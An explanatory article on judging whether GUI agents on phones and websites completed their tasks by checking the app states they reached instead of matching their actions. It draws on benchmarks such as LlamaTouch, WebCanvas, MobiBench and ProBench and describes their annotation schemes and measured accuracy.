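# Checking whether a GUI agent finished its task by the application states it reached

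## Why a list of actions cannot show that a task was finished

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating a graphical user interface on a phone, in a web browser or on a desktop computer. It taps, types and scrolls as a person would, and it stops when it judges the task complete. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that read screenshots from those that read structured text, such as a web page's tree of elements.

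Anyone who tests or trains a GUI agent has to decide whether it finished its task in each run. A person can judge the run, or a program can compare the agent's actions with a list of correct ones. A program can also check whether the app reached the conditions that a finished task requires, such as the right page being open or the right value being in a text box.

Both kinds of program need a record of the run. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a testbed for Android agents that saves a screenshot, the view hierarchy, the activity and the agent's action at every step. The view hierarchy is the tree of interface elements on the screen, with each element's type, text and status. The activity is Android's name for the app page or entry point in the foreground. The testbed also saves some facts about the system, such as which apps the phone has installed. Together, these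 records form the execution trace. The action trace contains only the actions and their parameters, such as where the agent tapped or what it typed. Most early tests of mobile agents used only the action trace.

### Comparing actions with a reference

In action matching, an annotator performs the task once, and the recording serves as the answer key. In the usual offline form, the agent never uses a live app. The test program shows it the first recorded screenshot, prompts it for the next action, and compares that action with the annotator's. The program then moves on to the second recorded screenshot, regardless of what the agent proposed.

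*Android in the Wild* (2023), a collection of 715,000 recorded episodes, includes rules for matching actions that later work adopted. Two actions match only if they are of the same type. Two taps must also be no more than 14 per cent of the screen apart, or fall inside the same detected element after its box is enlarged to 240 per cent of its size. Two scrolls match if they are along the same axis, vertical or horizontal. The partial score is the share of steps that match, and an episode is a complete match when every step matches.

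The method takes little effort to run and gives the same answer every time, which partly explains why it is still used. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) still evaluates models step by step along a reference path. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) keeps the 14 per cent tolerance for taps and requires the app name in an open-app action to match the reference string exactly after some normalising.

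Comparing an agent's actions with a reference list step by step fails as soon as the agent takes a detour. *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which letters stand for actions. The reference sequence is ABCDEFG, and the agent produces AXYBUVWEFFFGZ. The two match only in the first position, even though the agent later did B, E, F and G in the right order. The paper's benchmark, AndroidArena, therefore uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of actions that appears in both lists in the same order, even if other actions come between them. Here that is ABEFG, five of the seven reference actions.

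AndroidArena computes several graded scores from the subsequence. One is the task completion ratio, k/L, where L is the length of the reference and k is the position in the reference of the last matched action. The example scores 7/7 even though C and D never happened. For the yes-or-no verdict, Xing and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to read the run. Zhang and colleagues turned the subsequence into a pass-or-fail rule as a baseline for LlamaTouch. Under this rule, a run passes if it contains the whole reference in order. The example fails, although Xing and colleagues present it as a valid way to complete the task. Whether an agent can skip C and D depends on the app and can't be determined from the two lists of actions.

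Both rules can also reject a correct action because of its parameters. A button responds to a tap anywhere on it, but a dataset may accept only taps within a much smaller region. Typed text has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues show that searching the Google Play Store for either "Excel" or "Microsoft Excel" brings up the app, but a string comparison marks "Excel" wrong.

Test designers have added rules for such cases one at a time. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) accepts any tap inside the reference element. It also treats Android's back action as equal to tapping an on-screen "Back" button, and the open-app action as equal to tapping an element with the app's name. These rules cover only the equivalences that someone thought of. Widening the distance tolerance instead risks accepting wrong taps. The app screens that Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) collected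 for *MobiBench* have 36.5 interface elements on average, and on screens that crowded, a tolerance of 14 per cent can accept a tap on the neighbouring button.

The more serious problem is that most tasks have many correct paths. Zhang and colleagues give the example of reserving a rental car in Los Angeles on Expedia for the first week of June, at no more than $60 a day. The agent has to apply three filters, and all six possible orders are correct. A reference records only one of them, so the other five fail a step-by-step comparison. They also fail the subsequence rule, which allows extra actions but fixes the order of the required ones.

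Im and colleagues took 508 tasks in 66 apps from four existing sources and labelled the valid actions at each of 4,173 screens, finding an average of 2.95 per step. If an agent chose evenly among valid actions, a single-path reference would mark about two in three of its correct steps as errors. Over eight steps, roughly the average length of a task, the agent would match the whole reference about once in 5,700 runs. Real agents favour the obvious action, so the measured error is smaller, but it is still large. On a set of 105 tasks, human judges found that an agent running on GPT-4.1 finished 32.27 per cent, while a single-path test of the same tasks gave 16.18 per cent.

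A test that accepts only one path also lowers some models' scores more than others. In its best configuration, GPT-4.1 scored 42.72 per cent when the test accepted every labelled action and 27.36 per cent when it accepted only the reference action. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 32.68 and 23.03 per cent. GPT-4.1's lead shrinks from ten points to about four, so a single-path test can mislead even readers who only want to know which model is better and by how much.

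The same fault affects training. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it partial verifiability, meaning that several actions may be right on a given screen but the data can confirm only the demonstrated one. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, then treats correct alternatives as failures. Scores for individual steps on recorded data also come to predict poorly how many tasks the trained agent completes in a live app.

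An action trace records what the agent did but not the result, so even a trace that perfectly matches the expected actions cannot show that the task was finished. A tap on a "Reserve" button looks the same in the trace whether the booking went through or the page returned an error.

### Looking for the result

Human judges can avoid most of these errors because they look at the whole run and see what it achieved. Researchers still use their verdicts as the standard for measuring automatic checks, but reviewing runs is laborious. Zhang and colleagues tested four agents on 496 tasks, which makes nearly 2,000 runs to review, and every further agent adds another 496. *Android in the Wild* points out that watching an agent in real time takes constant attention and invites mistakes. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of computer-use runs, took roughly 800 hours of human work to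 label, with three-way annotation and a second check of the hard cases. Those labels cover one fixed collection of recordings, so people would still have to review the runs of any new agent.

An annotator can often write down in advance what a human judge would look for. Zhang and colleagues use the term "essential states" for the conditions that the app or system must have met if the task is finished. In their example, the agent is told to open Microsoft Excel, installing it if necessary, and go to the login page. The two essential states are that Excel is open and that it is on its login page. An agent that finds Excel already on the phone and one that has to install it first leave different action traces, but both reach these states. Checking for the states leaves out the search terms, repeated taps and wrong turns along the way.

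The program then searches the execution trace for each annotated state and applies a completion check, a rule for deciding from the matches whether the task was finished. LlamaTouch counts a task as finished when the trace contains all its essential states in order. This check identified about four in five of the runs that human judges considered finished, while both action-matching rules identified almost none.

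Simplified practice websites had been used for years to test agents by their outcomes, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) extended this to realistic websites in *WebArena*. They objected that many existing tests compared the surface form of action sequences and ignored both alternative solutions and whether the actions worked. So they hosted their own versions of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, wrote 812 tasks for them, and checked the results by program. In one task, the agent must ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York. Whatever actions the agent took, the program finds the latest post and checks that its address belongs to the New York forum and its text includes "a car in NYC".

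Zhou and colleagues could also query the databases behind their sites because they ran the sites. An outside tester has no such access to Expedia. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues checked the phone's screen instead, using the view hierarchy, which contains the text and status of each element. This let them cover 57 Android apps, most of them ordinary commercial products. Annotators mark the elements that matter and choose from a small set of statements about how each should match.

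### Recording more than one path

Other researchers kept using recordings but accepted more than one action at each step. In MobiBench, each task has one default path, and every screen on that path has a list of valid actions. Language models proposed candidates, annotators added and removed some, and three annotators then voted on each step. The test accepts any listed action, then shows the next screen of the default path and rewrites the agent's history as if it had taken the default action. This reduces the number of pages that must be recorded. Im and colleagues needed recordings of 991 app pages for their comparison with human judges, and they estimate that recording every valid path would have required about 6,533.

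Stored screenshots give every agent the same test whenever it is run, while live apps change with updates, advertisements and account data. Testing on screenshots also takes about a fifth of the time and saves a lot of programming. AndroidWorld, a live benchmark that checks app states with hand-written code, needed 17,458 lines for 116 tasks.

Im and colleagues report 94.72 per cent agreement with human evaluators, practically the same as AndroidWorld's 94.90. The 94.72 figure corresponds to the ratio between two overall success rates, 33.97 per cent on MobiBench and 32.27 per cent according to the human evaluators, so it can be high even when the verdicts on individual tasks differ. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the agent's success rate is 47.91 per cent on MobiBench but 17.36 per cent according to the human evaluators. Im and colleagues attribute this gap to the default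 path, because annotators tend to record the shortest route. An agent that picks a valid but roundabout action is put back on the short route at the next screen.

The format also gives the agent no chance to recover, because one invalid action fails the task. The test therefore cannot show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and gone back, which is a large part of what a usable agent has to do. The test has no pop-ups or crashes to interrupt the agent.

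*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) merges recorded paths into a graph, in which each node is an app page and each edge an action, and lets the agent explore it up to a step limit. On the simpler tasks, GPT-4o in the MobileAgent-v2 agent framework rose from 13.5 per cent on single paths to 25.5 per cent in the graph, while Qwen-VL-Max in the AppAgent-v1 framework fell from 20.5 to 12.6 per cent. The scores differ partly because single-path tests give the agent a correct history at every step, whereas in the graph each decision follows from the agent's own earlier ones, including its mistakes.

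The underlying collection holds about three million pages from 49 apps, but Xu and colleagues could not record the results of every possible search. They instead prepared a pool of queries and count any other query as invalid. An agent that types "Excel" could still fail if the pool holds only "Microsoft Excel".

An agent succeeds in such a graph by reaching the right final page, so this already checks states, but only recorded ones. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, has an offline part with the same design, for apps whose logins and changing content make live runs hard to repeat. The agent must reach the graph's end node and declare that it has finished. The graph's edges are actions that human annotators performed, with a 50-pixel tolerance for taps and some leeway for typed text, so the graph omits any correct route that none of them took.

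## Choosing the states a finished task must reach

A state is necessary if every run that finishes the task reaches it. A set of states is sufficient if reaching all of them guarantees that the task is finished. In a good list of essential states, every state is necessary and the whole set is sufficient. A check can reject a finished run if its list includes an unnecessary state, and it can accept an unfinished run if the list is not sufficient.

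The Excel task from Zhang and colleagues, which ends at the app's login page, can illustrate both errors. Suppose the annotator also requires Excel's page in the Google Play Store to be open, because the recorded run passed through it. An agent that finds Excel already on the phone never visits the store, so the check marks a finished task as unfinished, which is a false negative. Now suppose the annotator requires only that Excel is open. An agent that opens the app but stops before reaching the login page passes, which is a false positive.

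Let F be the set of runs that finish the task and A the set of runs that reach every annotated state. If the program recognises states without error, the check passes exactly the runs in A. If every annotated state is necessary, F ⊆ A and there are no false negatives. If the annotated states are together sufficient, A ⊆ F and there are no false positives. Adding a state can remove runs from A but cannot add any, so it can change the check's errors only by removing false positives or creating false negatives. An annotator who tightens a lenient check by adding states therefore risks failing correct runs, unless each new state is necessary.

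### Finding the necessary states

In automated planning, a program searches for actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. The field's formal term for a necessary state is a landmark, which *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines as a fact that must be true at some point in any plan that solves the task. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) gives the example of a smart home divided into cells, where a person can step only between adjacent cells. Every route from cell k2 to cell ba3 passes through h3 and ba1, so being in h3 and being in ba1 are both landmarks.

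Landmarks are hard to find even with a complete description of the possible moves. Finding all of them and their order is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether the task has a solution at all. Most programs therefore look for only some of them, as *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) explains. An annotator testing an agent on a commercial app doesn't have a complete description, and usually has to work from one recorded run and imagine other possible runs.

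*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) evaluates agents on live websites by checking "key nodes", which are steps that a task requires whatever path the agent takes, such as reaching a certain page or filling in a form. Annotators go through each click and entry in a recorded run and decide whether the task requires it. If it does, they record the resulting page address where possible, and otherwise the click or entry itself. A task counts as finished when the agent has reached all of the task's key nodes.

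One example from Pan and colleagues is the task of finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site. An agent can start from the site's home page or a search engine, and can choose the genre before or after sorting the list. On every path, they say, it must open the page of upcoming films, select the adventure genre and sort by popularity, so these are the three key nodes. The third depends on how the annotator read the instruction, which asks for top-rated films, not popular ones. If the page also offered a sort by review score, an agent that used it would arguably be right but would still fail.

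Many tasks don't allow a clear choice of key nodes. Pan and colleagues began with 780 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection, and removed 96 that no longer worked on the live sites. They discarded another 142, about a fifth of the remainder, because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define. The 542 tasks they kept have 2,439 key nodes, an average of 4.5 per task. Two people reviewed each annotator's work, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may still overlook valid paths, which would penalise correct runs. The procedure also examines one step at a time, so it can show that each step is necessary but not that the chosen steps together are sufficient.

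Choosing the states from the task instruction makes them depend less on one recording. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) asks a language model for the smallest set of facts about the goal that would determine whether the task is complete. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) also starts by deriving the completion conditions, then looks for evidence of each. A list made this way can still include steps that an agent could skip. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) therefore separates actions from verification in its instructions to the language model that judges whether the task was done. For example, an agent told to delete a file must delete it, but need not check that it is gone.

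Requiring states in a fixed order can fail correct runs when the task leaves the order open, just as requiring an unnecessary state can. LlamaTouch requires the annotated order even for tasks such as setting car-rental filters on Expedia, where any order would do. This matters less because most LlamaTouch tasks have all their essential states on one screen.

### When the last screen is enough

In LlamaTouch, 441 of the 496 tasks have essential states on a single screen, 53 on two screens and 2 on three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most tasks need only a check of the final state. In Pan and colleagues' test set, however, annotators judged that reaching the last key node guaranteed completion for only 46 of the 104 tasks.

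The 89 per cent and 44 per cent figures measure different things, so they need not conflict. The LlamaTouch figure records where annotators placed their marks, and Zhang and colleagues did not separately test whether the marked states were sufficient. The WebCanvas figure is a direct judgement of sufficiency. LlamaTouch's check also passed more runs than human judges did. That would be expected if some of its sets of states were insufficient, but loose matching could have the same effect.

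A LlamaTouch screen also usually carries more information than a key node, which is a single condition. LlamaTouch has 1,379 essential states, almost three per task, and several can be on the same screen. For the task of emptying a shopping cart at Best Buy, an American electronics shop, the annotator marked two pieces of text on the last screen. One shows that the cart is empty, and the other identifies the page as Best Buy's cart. One WebCanvas task is to use the review site Yelp to find parking for limousines in California City with free wi-fi. One of its key nodes requires only that the page address contain the setting for free wi-fi, so by itself it would also accept a search for cafés in Boston with that setting.

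Some of the difference comes from the tasks. When the task is to empty a cart, the final screen shows the result, but many web tasks require a series of filters, and the last filter may not reveal the others. Pan and colleagues conclude that checking only the final state is inadequate on live websites, but their count supports a narrower conclusion, that checking only the last key node is often inadequate. Websites often keep several filters in one address, so checking the whole final address and page might have been enough for more than 46 tasks.

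The last screen is enough to judge a task when it shows that every condition in the instruction was met. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) divides phone tasks on this basis. Checking the current balance in Alipay, a Chinese payment app, is a "state-related" task, because a screen showing the correct balance is enough to confirm success, whatever steps the agent took. Finding the highest-rated sushi restaurant in Tokyo and opening its full menu is a "process-related" task, because the menu doesn't show that the restaurant has the highest rating and may not show that it is in Tokyo.

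This division isn't always clear. One of ProBench's state-related tasks is to sort restaurants by distance in Google Maps and view the reviews of the nearest American one. A page of reviews would not normally show that the agent had sorted the restaurants, or that no other American restaurant was closer.

The tester can also leave the decision until after the run. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first gives a model judge the action log and the last three screenshots. The judge can return only "Success" or "Uncertain", and must return "Uncertain" if it can't verify any one of the conditions, such as a filter from an earlier step. Later stages examine more of the run. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds the browser's requests to the website as evidence, because these can contain search terms and filter settings that a screenshot doesn't show.

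### Whether finding the cheapest item requires sorting

Yang and colleagues use the task of buying the cheapest wireless mouse to explain the need for process information. One agent searches for wireless mice, sorts the results by price from low to high, selects the cheapest and goes to the purchase page. Another searches but doesn't sort, and picks a mouse more or less at random before going to the purchase page. Both runs end with a wireless mouse on a confirmation screen, so a check of that screen alone passes both. The mice and prices may differ, but neither screen shows what the other mice for sale cost.

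ProBench has 149 state-related and 68 process-related tasks in 34 Chinese and English apps. The evaluator is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives the instruction and the final screenshot. For process-related tasks, it also receives a written list of the agent's actions. The test program can produce this list either by finding the smallest clickable element around each tap and recording its label, or by having a model compare the screenshots before and after the tap and describe what happened.

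According to human judges, the evaluator was correct on 96.0 per cent of the state-related tasks. On process-related tasks, it was correct 89.7 per cent of the time when it used element labels and 94.1 per cent when it compared screenshots. Labels can be missing or misleading in some apps, which probably explains their lower figure. Yang and colleagues nevertheless used labels for their main results.

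In those results, Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent finished 45.6 per cent of the state-related tasks and 27.9 per cent of the process-related ones. Evaluator errors probably do not explain the whole gap. If the evaluator's error rate of about 10 per cent also holds for these runs, and every error failed a correct run, the process-related figure would rise only to about 38 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the human judges applied the right standard. If they thought sorting was required when it was not, they would agree with the evaluator's mistake.

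An agent can buy the cheapest mouse without sorting by price. It can compare six mice on one screen, or scroll through a longer list and keep track of the lowest price. Sorting also doesn't guarantee the right purchase, because the first result may be an advertisement or a mouse pad, and the agent may choose the wrong item anyway. In every correct run, the agent buys a mouse at the lowest price on offer. A tester who runs the shop, as in WebArena, can look up that price in its database. If someone else runs the shop, the tester can use sorting as indirect evidence that the agent bought the cheapest mouse.

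The quality of this evidence depends on the number of items. On an Amazon task about the price of goggles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scrolled through the results without sorting them and took one price as the answer. Yang and colleagues present this as a failure to notice that the task implied a sort. That verdict is reasonable because the search returns far more products than the agent looked at, but the same behaviour would have been correct if there had been only six results.

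Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, allow for this difference. Their model judge, WebJudge, first extracts the requirements from an instruction. In the prompt for their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, words such as "cheapest", "highest" and "newest" require the agent to use the site's sort function, unless the page already displays all the available items and the agent need only choose the right one. The general-purpose version of the prompt keeps the sorting rule but omits this exception, so WebJudge is more likely to fail an agent that correctly compared a short list by eye.

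The same prompt treats price ranges strictly. If the task specifies less than $50 and the agent filters for less than $25, the run fails. This is right when the user wants to see everything under $50, because the narrower filter hides some of those items. But if the user wants any one item under $50, the exact filter is unnecessary, since an item under $25 will do.

The disjunctive landmarks used in *The LAMA Planner* (2014), a planning paper, suit the mouse task better. Each is a set of facts, at least one of which must be true at some point. For the mouse, the condition could be that the agent either sorted the results by price or viewed all of them. An agent that picked the cheapest mouse by chance would still fail, but a tester may prefer that when checking whether the agent can do the task reliably. The completion checks in LlamaTouch and WebCanvas can't express this alternative because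 they require every annotated condition to be met. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future improvement in which different paths have different essential states annotated.

Sorting is necessary when the instruction asks for it. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a model judge accepts any route to the right end state unless the instruction names a route or control, such as "using the date filter". ProBench's process-related tasks include some whose instructions ask for sorting and some whose instructions don't. One asks for comedy videos on YouTube "sorted by most views", so an agent that doesn't sort has not done what the user asked. The goggles task mentions only a price, and Yang and colleagues inferred that the agent should sort to find it.

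### Conditions that already hold at the start

A necessary state is no evidence that the agent did anything if it was already true at the start. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* notes that every fact in the initial situation is trivially a landmark, since every plan starts with it true. If all the annotated states are true before the agent acts, an agent that does nothing can pass.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the task "Delete YouTube in the Google Play Store". An annotator whose phone has YouTube will record a tap on the "Uninstall" button and may mark it as essential. If so, an agent on a phone without YouTube fails the check even if it looks for the app and correctly reports that it isn't there, because there is no button to tap. LlamaTouch also lets annotators require that an app be absent from the phone's list of installed apps. That condition avoids the false negative, but on a phone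 without YouTube it also passes an agent that never opens the Play Store.

Liu and colleagues have an explicit rule for such cases. If something the task requires was already true before the agent started, the agent need not do it again, and the run succeeds as long as the final state is correct. Their example is a task to create a note called "Shopping" when one already exists. The rule is reasonable if the user only wants a note with that name, but less so if they want a new, empty note and the existing one has an old list in it. It works best for instructions about a lasting condition, such as having Wi-Fi on. If Wi-Fi is already on, an agent that taps the switch turns it off.

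With the rule, testers can score such a run, but they still learn little from it about whether the agent can create a note. They can avoid the problem by controlling the starting state. Zhang and colleagues prepare an Android system image and use setup scripts, while Liu and colleagues restore the phone from a snapshot. Yang and colleagues clear the history in every app by hand before each run. Otherwise, if a shopping app remembered the last sort order, one agent could get credit for another's work. Testers can also run the completion check on an agent that does nothing, to find tasks whose conditions are met from the start.

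Some tasks are impossible from the start. In planning, every fact counts as a landmark of an unsolvable task, because no successful plan exists that could leave it out. The annotator therefore can't choose states by asking which ones are necessary. If the annotated states describe a result that can't occur, the check fails every agent, including one that correctly recognises the problem. Liu and colleagues let their judge pass an agent that reports the impossibility, for example by writing "not found" when a task asks for three reviews of a product that has none. WebJudge similarly passes a correct search that returns no results.

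### States that must be absent, and side effects

Some tasks end with something removed. For these, LlamaTouch has an "exclude" condition, which requires that a certain element not appear on the screen. Absence is weak evidence by itself, because an item that was never deleted is also missing from the screen when the agent is on the home screen, the page has not finished loading, or the list is scrolled to a different part. The annotator therefore has to add conditions that establish which page is open and that the relevant part of it is visible. Best Buy's app makes this easier by displaying a message when the cart is empty, so the check can look for that message.

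When a form disappears after the agent presses "Send", the app may have sent the message, saved it as a draft or discarded it. *From Interaction to Capability* tells its model not to accept a draft, an attempt or the disappearance of a form as confirmation. The check needs evidence that the app sent the message, such as its presence in the list of sent mail.

An agent may also reach a required state and then undo it. For example, it could add the right mouse to the cart, then remove it while trying to change the quantity. A check that searches the whole execution trace would find the screen with the mouse in the cart and pass the run. So the annotator has to distinguish milestones, which the agent must reach at some point, from conditions that must hold at the end. *Back to Basics* instructs its judge to use the last state when an agent has changed the same thing several times. LlamaTouch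 checks installed apps at the end of the trace but accepts a matching screen from anywhere in the run.

Side effects are harder to cover. An agent told to delete YouTube might also delete YouTube Kids, and one told to buy a mouse might also accept an extended warranty. If the user's request includes leaving everything else alone, states that describe only the requested result are not enough, because a check that allows detours also allows harmful extra actions.

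An annotator can exclude a few likely side effects, such as a second item in the cart, but can't list everything an agent might change on a phone or in an online account. Many of those changes would never appear on a screen the agent visits. Pan and colleagues limit the danger by choosing tasks that need no login or personal information and involve no irreversible actions. This protects websites and their users during testing, but it also leaves out the tasks in which an unrequested action would do the most harm.

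## Describing and annotating the states

Once an annotator has decided which states a finished task must reach, they have to describe those states in a form that a program can compare with the execution trace. For "the cart is empty", they have to specify which text on which page would show it, and whether that text must be identical or only similar. Zhang and colleagues give LlamaTouch's annotators six primitives for this, each a kind of statement about the screen, the phone or the agent's action. Annotators write them with nine keywords.

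### The nine keywords in LlamaTouch

Annotators attach the keywords to a recorded run of the task. In the table, n is the number of an element on a recorded screen, and the last column shows how many essential states of each kind are in the dataset.

| Primitive | Keyword | What it requires | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | `activity` | The same activity is in the foreground as in the recording | 490 |
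| Screen info | `fuzzy<-1>` | The whole screen has roughly the same content as the recorded one | 31 |
| UI component | `exact<n>`, `exclude<n>` | Element n is present and identical, or is absent | 698 |
| Textbox | `fuzzy<n>` | Some text on the screen is similar in meaning to the text of element n | 51 |
| Installation | `installed<app>`, `uninstalled<app>` | The phone has the named app, or doesn't have it | 10 |
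| Action | `click<n>`, `type<text>` | The agent tapped element n, or typed the given text | 99 |

Exact component matches make up 51 per cent of the 1,379 states, and activity matches 36 per cent.

An activity match shows which page of an app is open. For example, Android's main settings page and its Wi-Fi page have different activity names. This match is coarse but takes little compute, and 442 of the 496 tasks use it, usually to establish the page before other keywords check its content. It doesn't work for apps that show many pages under one activity name. For those, annotators can use screen info, which compares the text and structure of the entire screen and tolerates some differences.

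The `exact` keyword checks all of a single element's attributes in the view hierarchy, including its type, its text and whether it is selected. It can check that a switch is on, that a box is ticked or that a label contains the right text. The annotator can't choose which attributes to check, so the element's type must match even when only the text matters. An app update that turns a plain label into a button could therefore make a correct run fail.

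The textbox primitive is for text that can vary without affecting the result. Zhang and colleagues give search boxes and website addresses as examples. With `fuzzy`, an agent's search for "Excel" can match a recording in which the annotator typed "Microsoft Excel".

For the two installation keywords, the program looks for the app's name in the phone's list of apps, which it gets from a standard Android command, rather than checking the screen. Zhang and colleagues added these keywords because *Android in the Wild*, the source of some of their tasks, has instructions such as installing YouTube Kids. They note that testers could write similar keywords for other facts about the system, but installed apps are the only such fact LlamaTouch checks.

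Every value in an annotation comes from the recorded screens, except app names and typed text. For example, the keyword `exact<13>` refers to whatever element 13 contained when the annotator performed the task. This makes annotation quick, but limits what an annotator can require. No keyword can express "at most $60 a day", the budget in the Expedia task, so the annotator has to mark something that indicates the right price filter. The `exclude` keyword can rule out an extended warranty in the cart only if a warranty appeared somewhere in the recording, and a careful annotator's run is unlikely to include one.

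### Why some actions remain

Zhang and colleagues designed LlamaTouch to avoid comparing actions, but they kept `click` and `type` for cases where the screen doesn't show enough to confirm what the agent did. Their example is typing the correct captcha. Another case would be a button that sends a request without changing anything on the page, so that the recorded tap is the only evidence.

Annotators used these keywords sparingly. The recorded runs contain 2,192 taps and 173 text entries, while the annotations require 98 taps and one text entry. But the required taps are spread over 93 tasks, so nearly one task in five still depends partly on an action.

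Checking those tasks has the same weaknesses as action matching, except for the problem of tap coordinates. LlamaTouch identifies the tapped element by its XPath, which describes the element's position in the view hierarchy, so a tap anywhere on the element counts.

An annotator can sometimes replace an action with a state, such as `uninstalled<YouTube>` instead of a tap on the "Uninstall" button. Most apps don't offer such a direct check of the result, and only three tasks in the dataset use the `uninstalled` keyword.

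### From a task to its annotation

Zhang and colleagues started with the instructions, taking 102 from *Android in the Wild*. People and language models wrote another 394, using the names, categories and descriptions of popular apps in the Google Play Store. People then removed duplicates, impossible tasks and tasks they considered far too complex.

Next, a human annotator performs each task on an emulator or a real phone while a tool records the execution trace. The tasks from *Android in the Wild* needed new recordings because the original ones had no view hierarchies. Annotators had to complete each task in the simplest way, without unnecessary steps. Their recordings range from 2 to 42 steps.

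A second tool then displays the whole run. It reads each screen's view hierarchy, picks out the visible elements that matter to a user, and draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot. The annotator chooses the boxes that show the task is done and attaches a keyword to each number.

The Best Buy task, "empty the shopping cart on bestbuy", took the annotator five taps. On the last screen, box 13 surrounds the words "Your cart is empty", and the annotator marked it `exact<13>`. The other annotation, `exact<27>`, establishes that the page is Best Buy's cart. In their slides, *A Faithful and Scalable Testbed for Mobile UI Task Automation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues identify element 27 as the address field, which reads "bestbuy.com/cart". The annotator therefore performed the task on Best Buy's website in the phone's browser. An activity match would have added little, because a browser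 typically shows every website under the same activity name.

The check needs both elements. `exact<13>` alone would accept an empty cart at another shop, and `exact<27>` alone would accept a full cart at Best Buy. The main advantage of marking single elements over comparing whole screens is that the annotation ignores everything else on the page, including advertisements and recommended products.

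Matching the address exactly is still risky, because a correct run would fail if the site added a tracking code to the end. Zhang and colleagues suggest fuzzy matching for addresses, but that could be too lenient here, since the address of another shop's cart might be similar enough to pass. LlamaTouch has no keyword that requires only part of a text, such as the words "bestbuy" and "cart".

### Depending on one recorded run

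Six LlamaTouch authors made the recordings and annotations. When one annotator was unsure about something, three or more settled it by consensus. This procedure doesn't catch unnoticed mistakes, because an annotator who is wrongly sure about a state has no reason to ask anyone else.

A single recording makes such mistakes more likely. It shows one route from one starting condition, on a phone with particular apps installed and particular accounts logged in. A step that was necessary on that phone can look necessary in general, as the tap on "Uninstall" does in the YouTube task. Annotators are instructed to use the simplest route, which keeps detours out of the annotation but also means they see little of what the app does when an agent takes a longer route.

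Zhang and colleagues expect that expert reviewers could correct much of this bias. But reviewers who look only at the recording would see the same route as the annotator, so they would have to know the app well or try it themselves. A second recording from a different starting condition would be a more direct test, because if both runs finish the task, a correct set of essential states has to accept both.

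### Addresses and elements in WebCanvas

WebCanvas describes states on websites, where a program can read every page's address. Each key node combines a target, the thing to inspect, with a match function, the rule for comparing the target with the annotation. Pan and colleagues define three targets and three match functions, and allow seven of the nine combinations.

| Target | Match functions allowed | Example |
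|---|---|---|
| URL (the page address) | exact, include, semantic | On Yelp, the address includes `WiFi.free` |
| Element path | exact | On Steam, the agent clicked the button that adds all extra content to the cart |
| Element value | exact, include, semantic | In Uniqlo's store finder, the text is a search for Washington, D.C. |

An exact match requires the whole value to be the same, while an include match requires the value to contain given text. In a semantic match, a language model compares the value with a rule that the annotator writes in ordinary words. The element path gives the element's position in the page's tree, much like the XPath in LlamaTouch. It allows only exact matching because a nearly correct path can belong to a different button.

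The wording of a semantic rule can change the verdict. Pan and colleagues' prompt tells the language model that "Brooklyn" should score 0 if the rule is that the place is New York, but 1 if the rule is that the place is in New York. The model can also return a value in between. For a rule about looking for red clothes, the prompt suggests 0.85 for "bright red Clothing" and 0.5 for "green Clothes". An annotator writing such a rule therefore has to consider which near misses the user would accept.

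Pan and colleagues prefer page addresses to page elements because a redesign can move a button and break the path used to locate it, while the page's address stays the same. WebCanvas' guide for annotators, *How to Define Key Nodes & Evaluation Functions*, advises against requiring an exact match on a whole address because the same page may be available with or without the "https" prefix, or under a different country's domain.

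WebCanvas' *2. Annotation*, another part of the guide, works through the task of finding the game Dota 2 on Steam, an online games shop, and adding all its downloadable extras to the cart. The annotator opens Steam, starts recording with a browser plugin, searches for the game, opens its page and presses the button that adds the extras. Three of these steps become key nodes:

- The agent is on Steam's website, checked with an include match on the address.
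- It is on the game's page, checked by looking for `app/570/Dota_2/` in the address.
- It has pressed the button, checked with an exact match on the element path.

The search is not a key node because an agent could reach the game's page from Google. The key node for Steam's website adds little to the final verdict, since an agent on the game's page is already on Steam, but it gives partial credit to an agent that gets no further. The last key node has the same weakness as LlamaTouch's `click`, because it confirms that the agent pressed the button but not that the extras reached the cart.

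To check a click, the program must also know which element the agent clicked. This was a problem for agents that work only from screenshots, because they give screen coordinates instead of naming an element. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues changed the method so that a script in the web page detects the clicks and identifies the elements. An update in August 2024 had added checks on the agent's final answer and on data it saves during the task. Many web tasks ask for information, and neither a page address nor a click can show that the agent reported it correctly.

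Annotators still have to specify the conditions in advance. Pan and colleagues give the example of booking a flight to Hawaii next month if the weather is favourable. The correct outcome is a booking in some runs and no booking in others, so no fixed list of key nodes can cover both. Pan and colleagues also left out tasks that mention specific dates or times.

### Reviewing the annotations

The trained annotators for WebCanvas were several of the paper's authors and five senior computer science undergraduates. Pan and colleagues paid them by the task, with bonuses for quality, and held regular meetings to discuss difficult cases. Two people separately reviewed every task, whereas LlamaTouch involved other annotators only when the first was unsure. The WebCanvas procedure is therefore more likely to catch mistakes in annotations that the first annotator was sure about.

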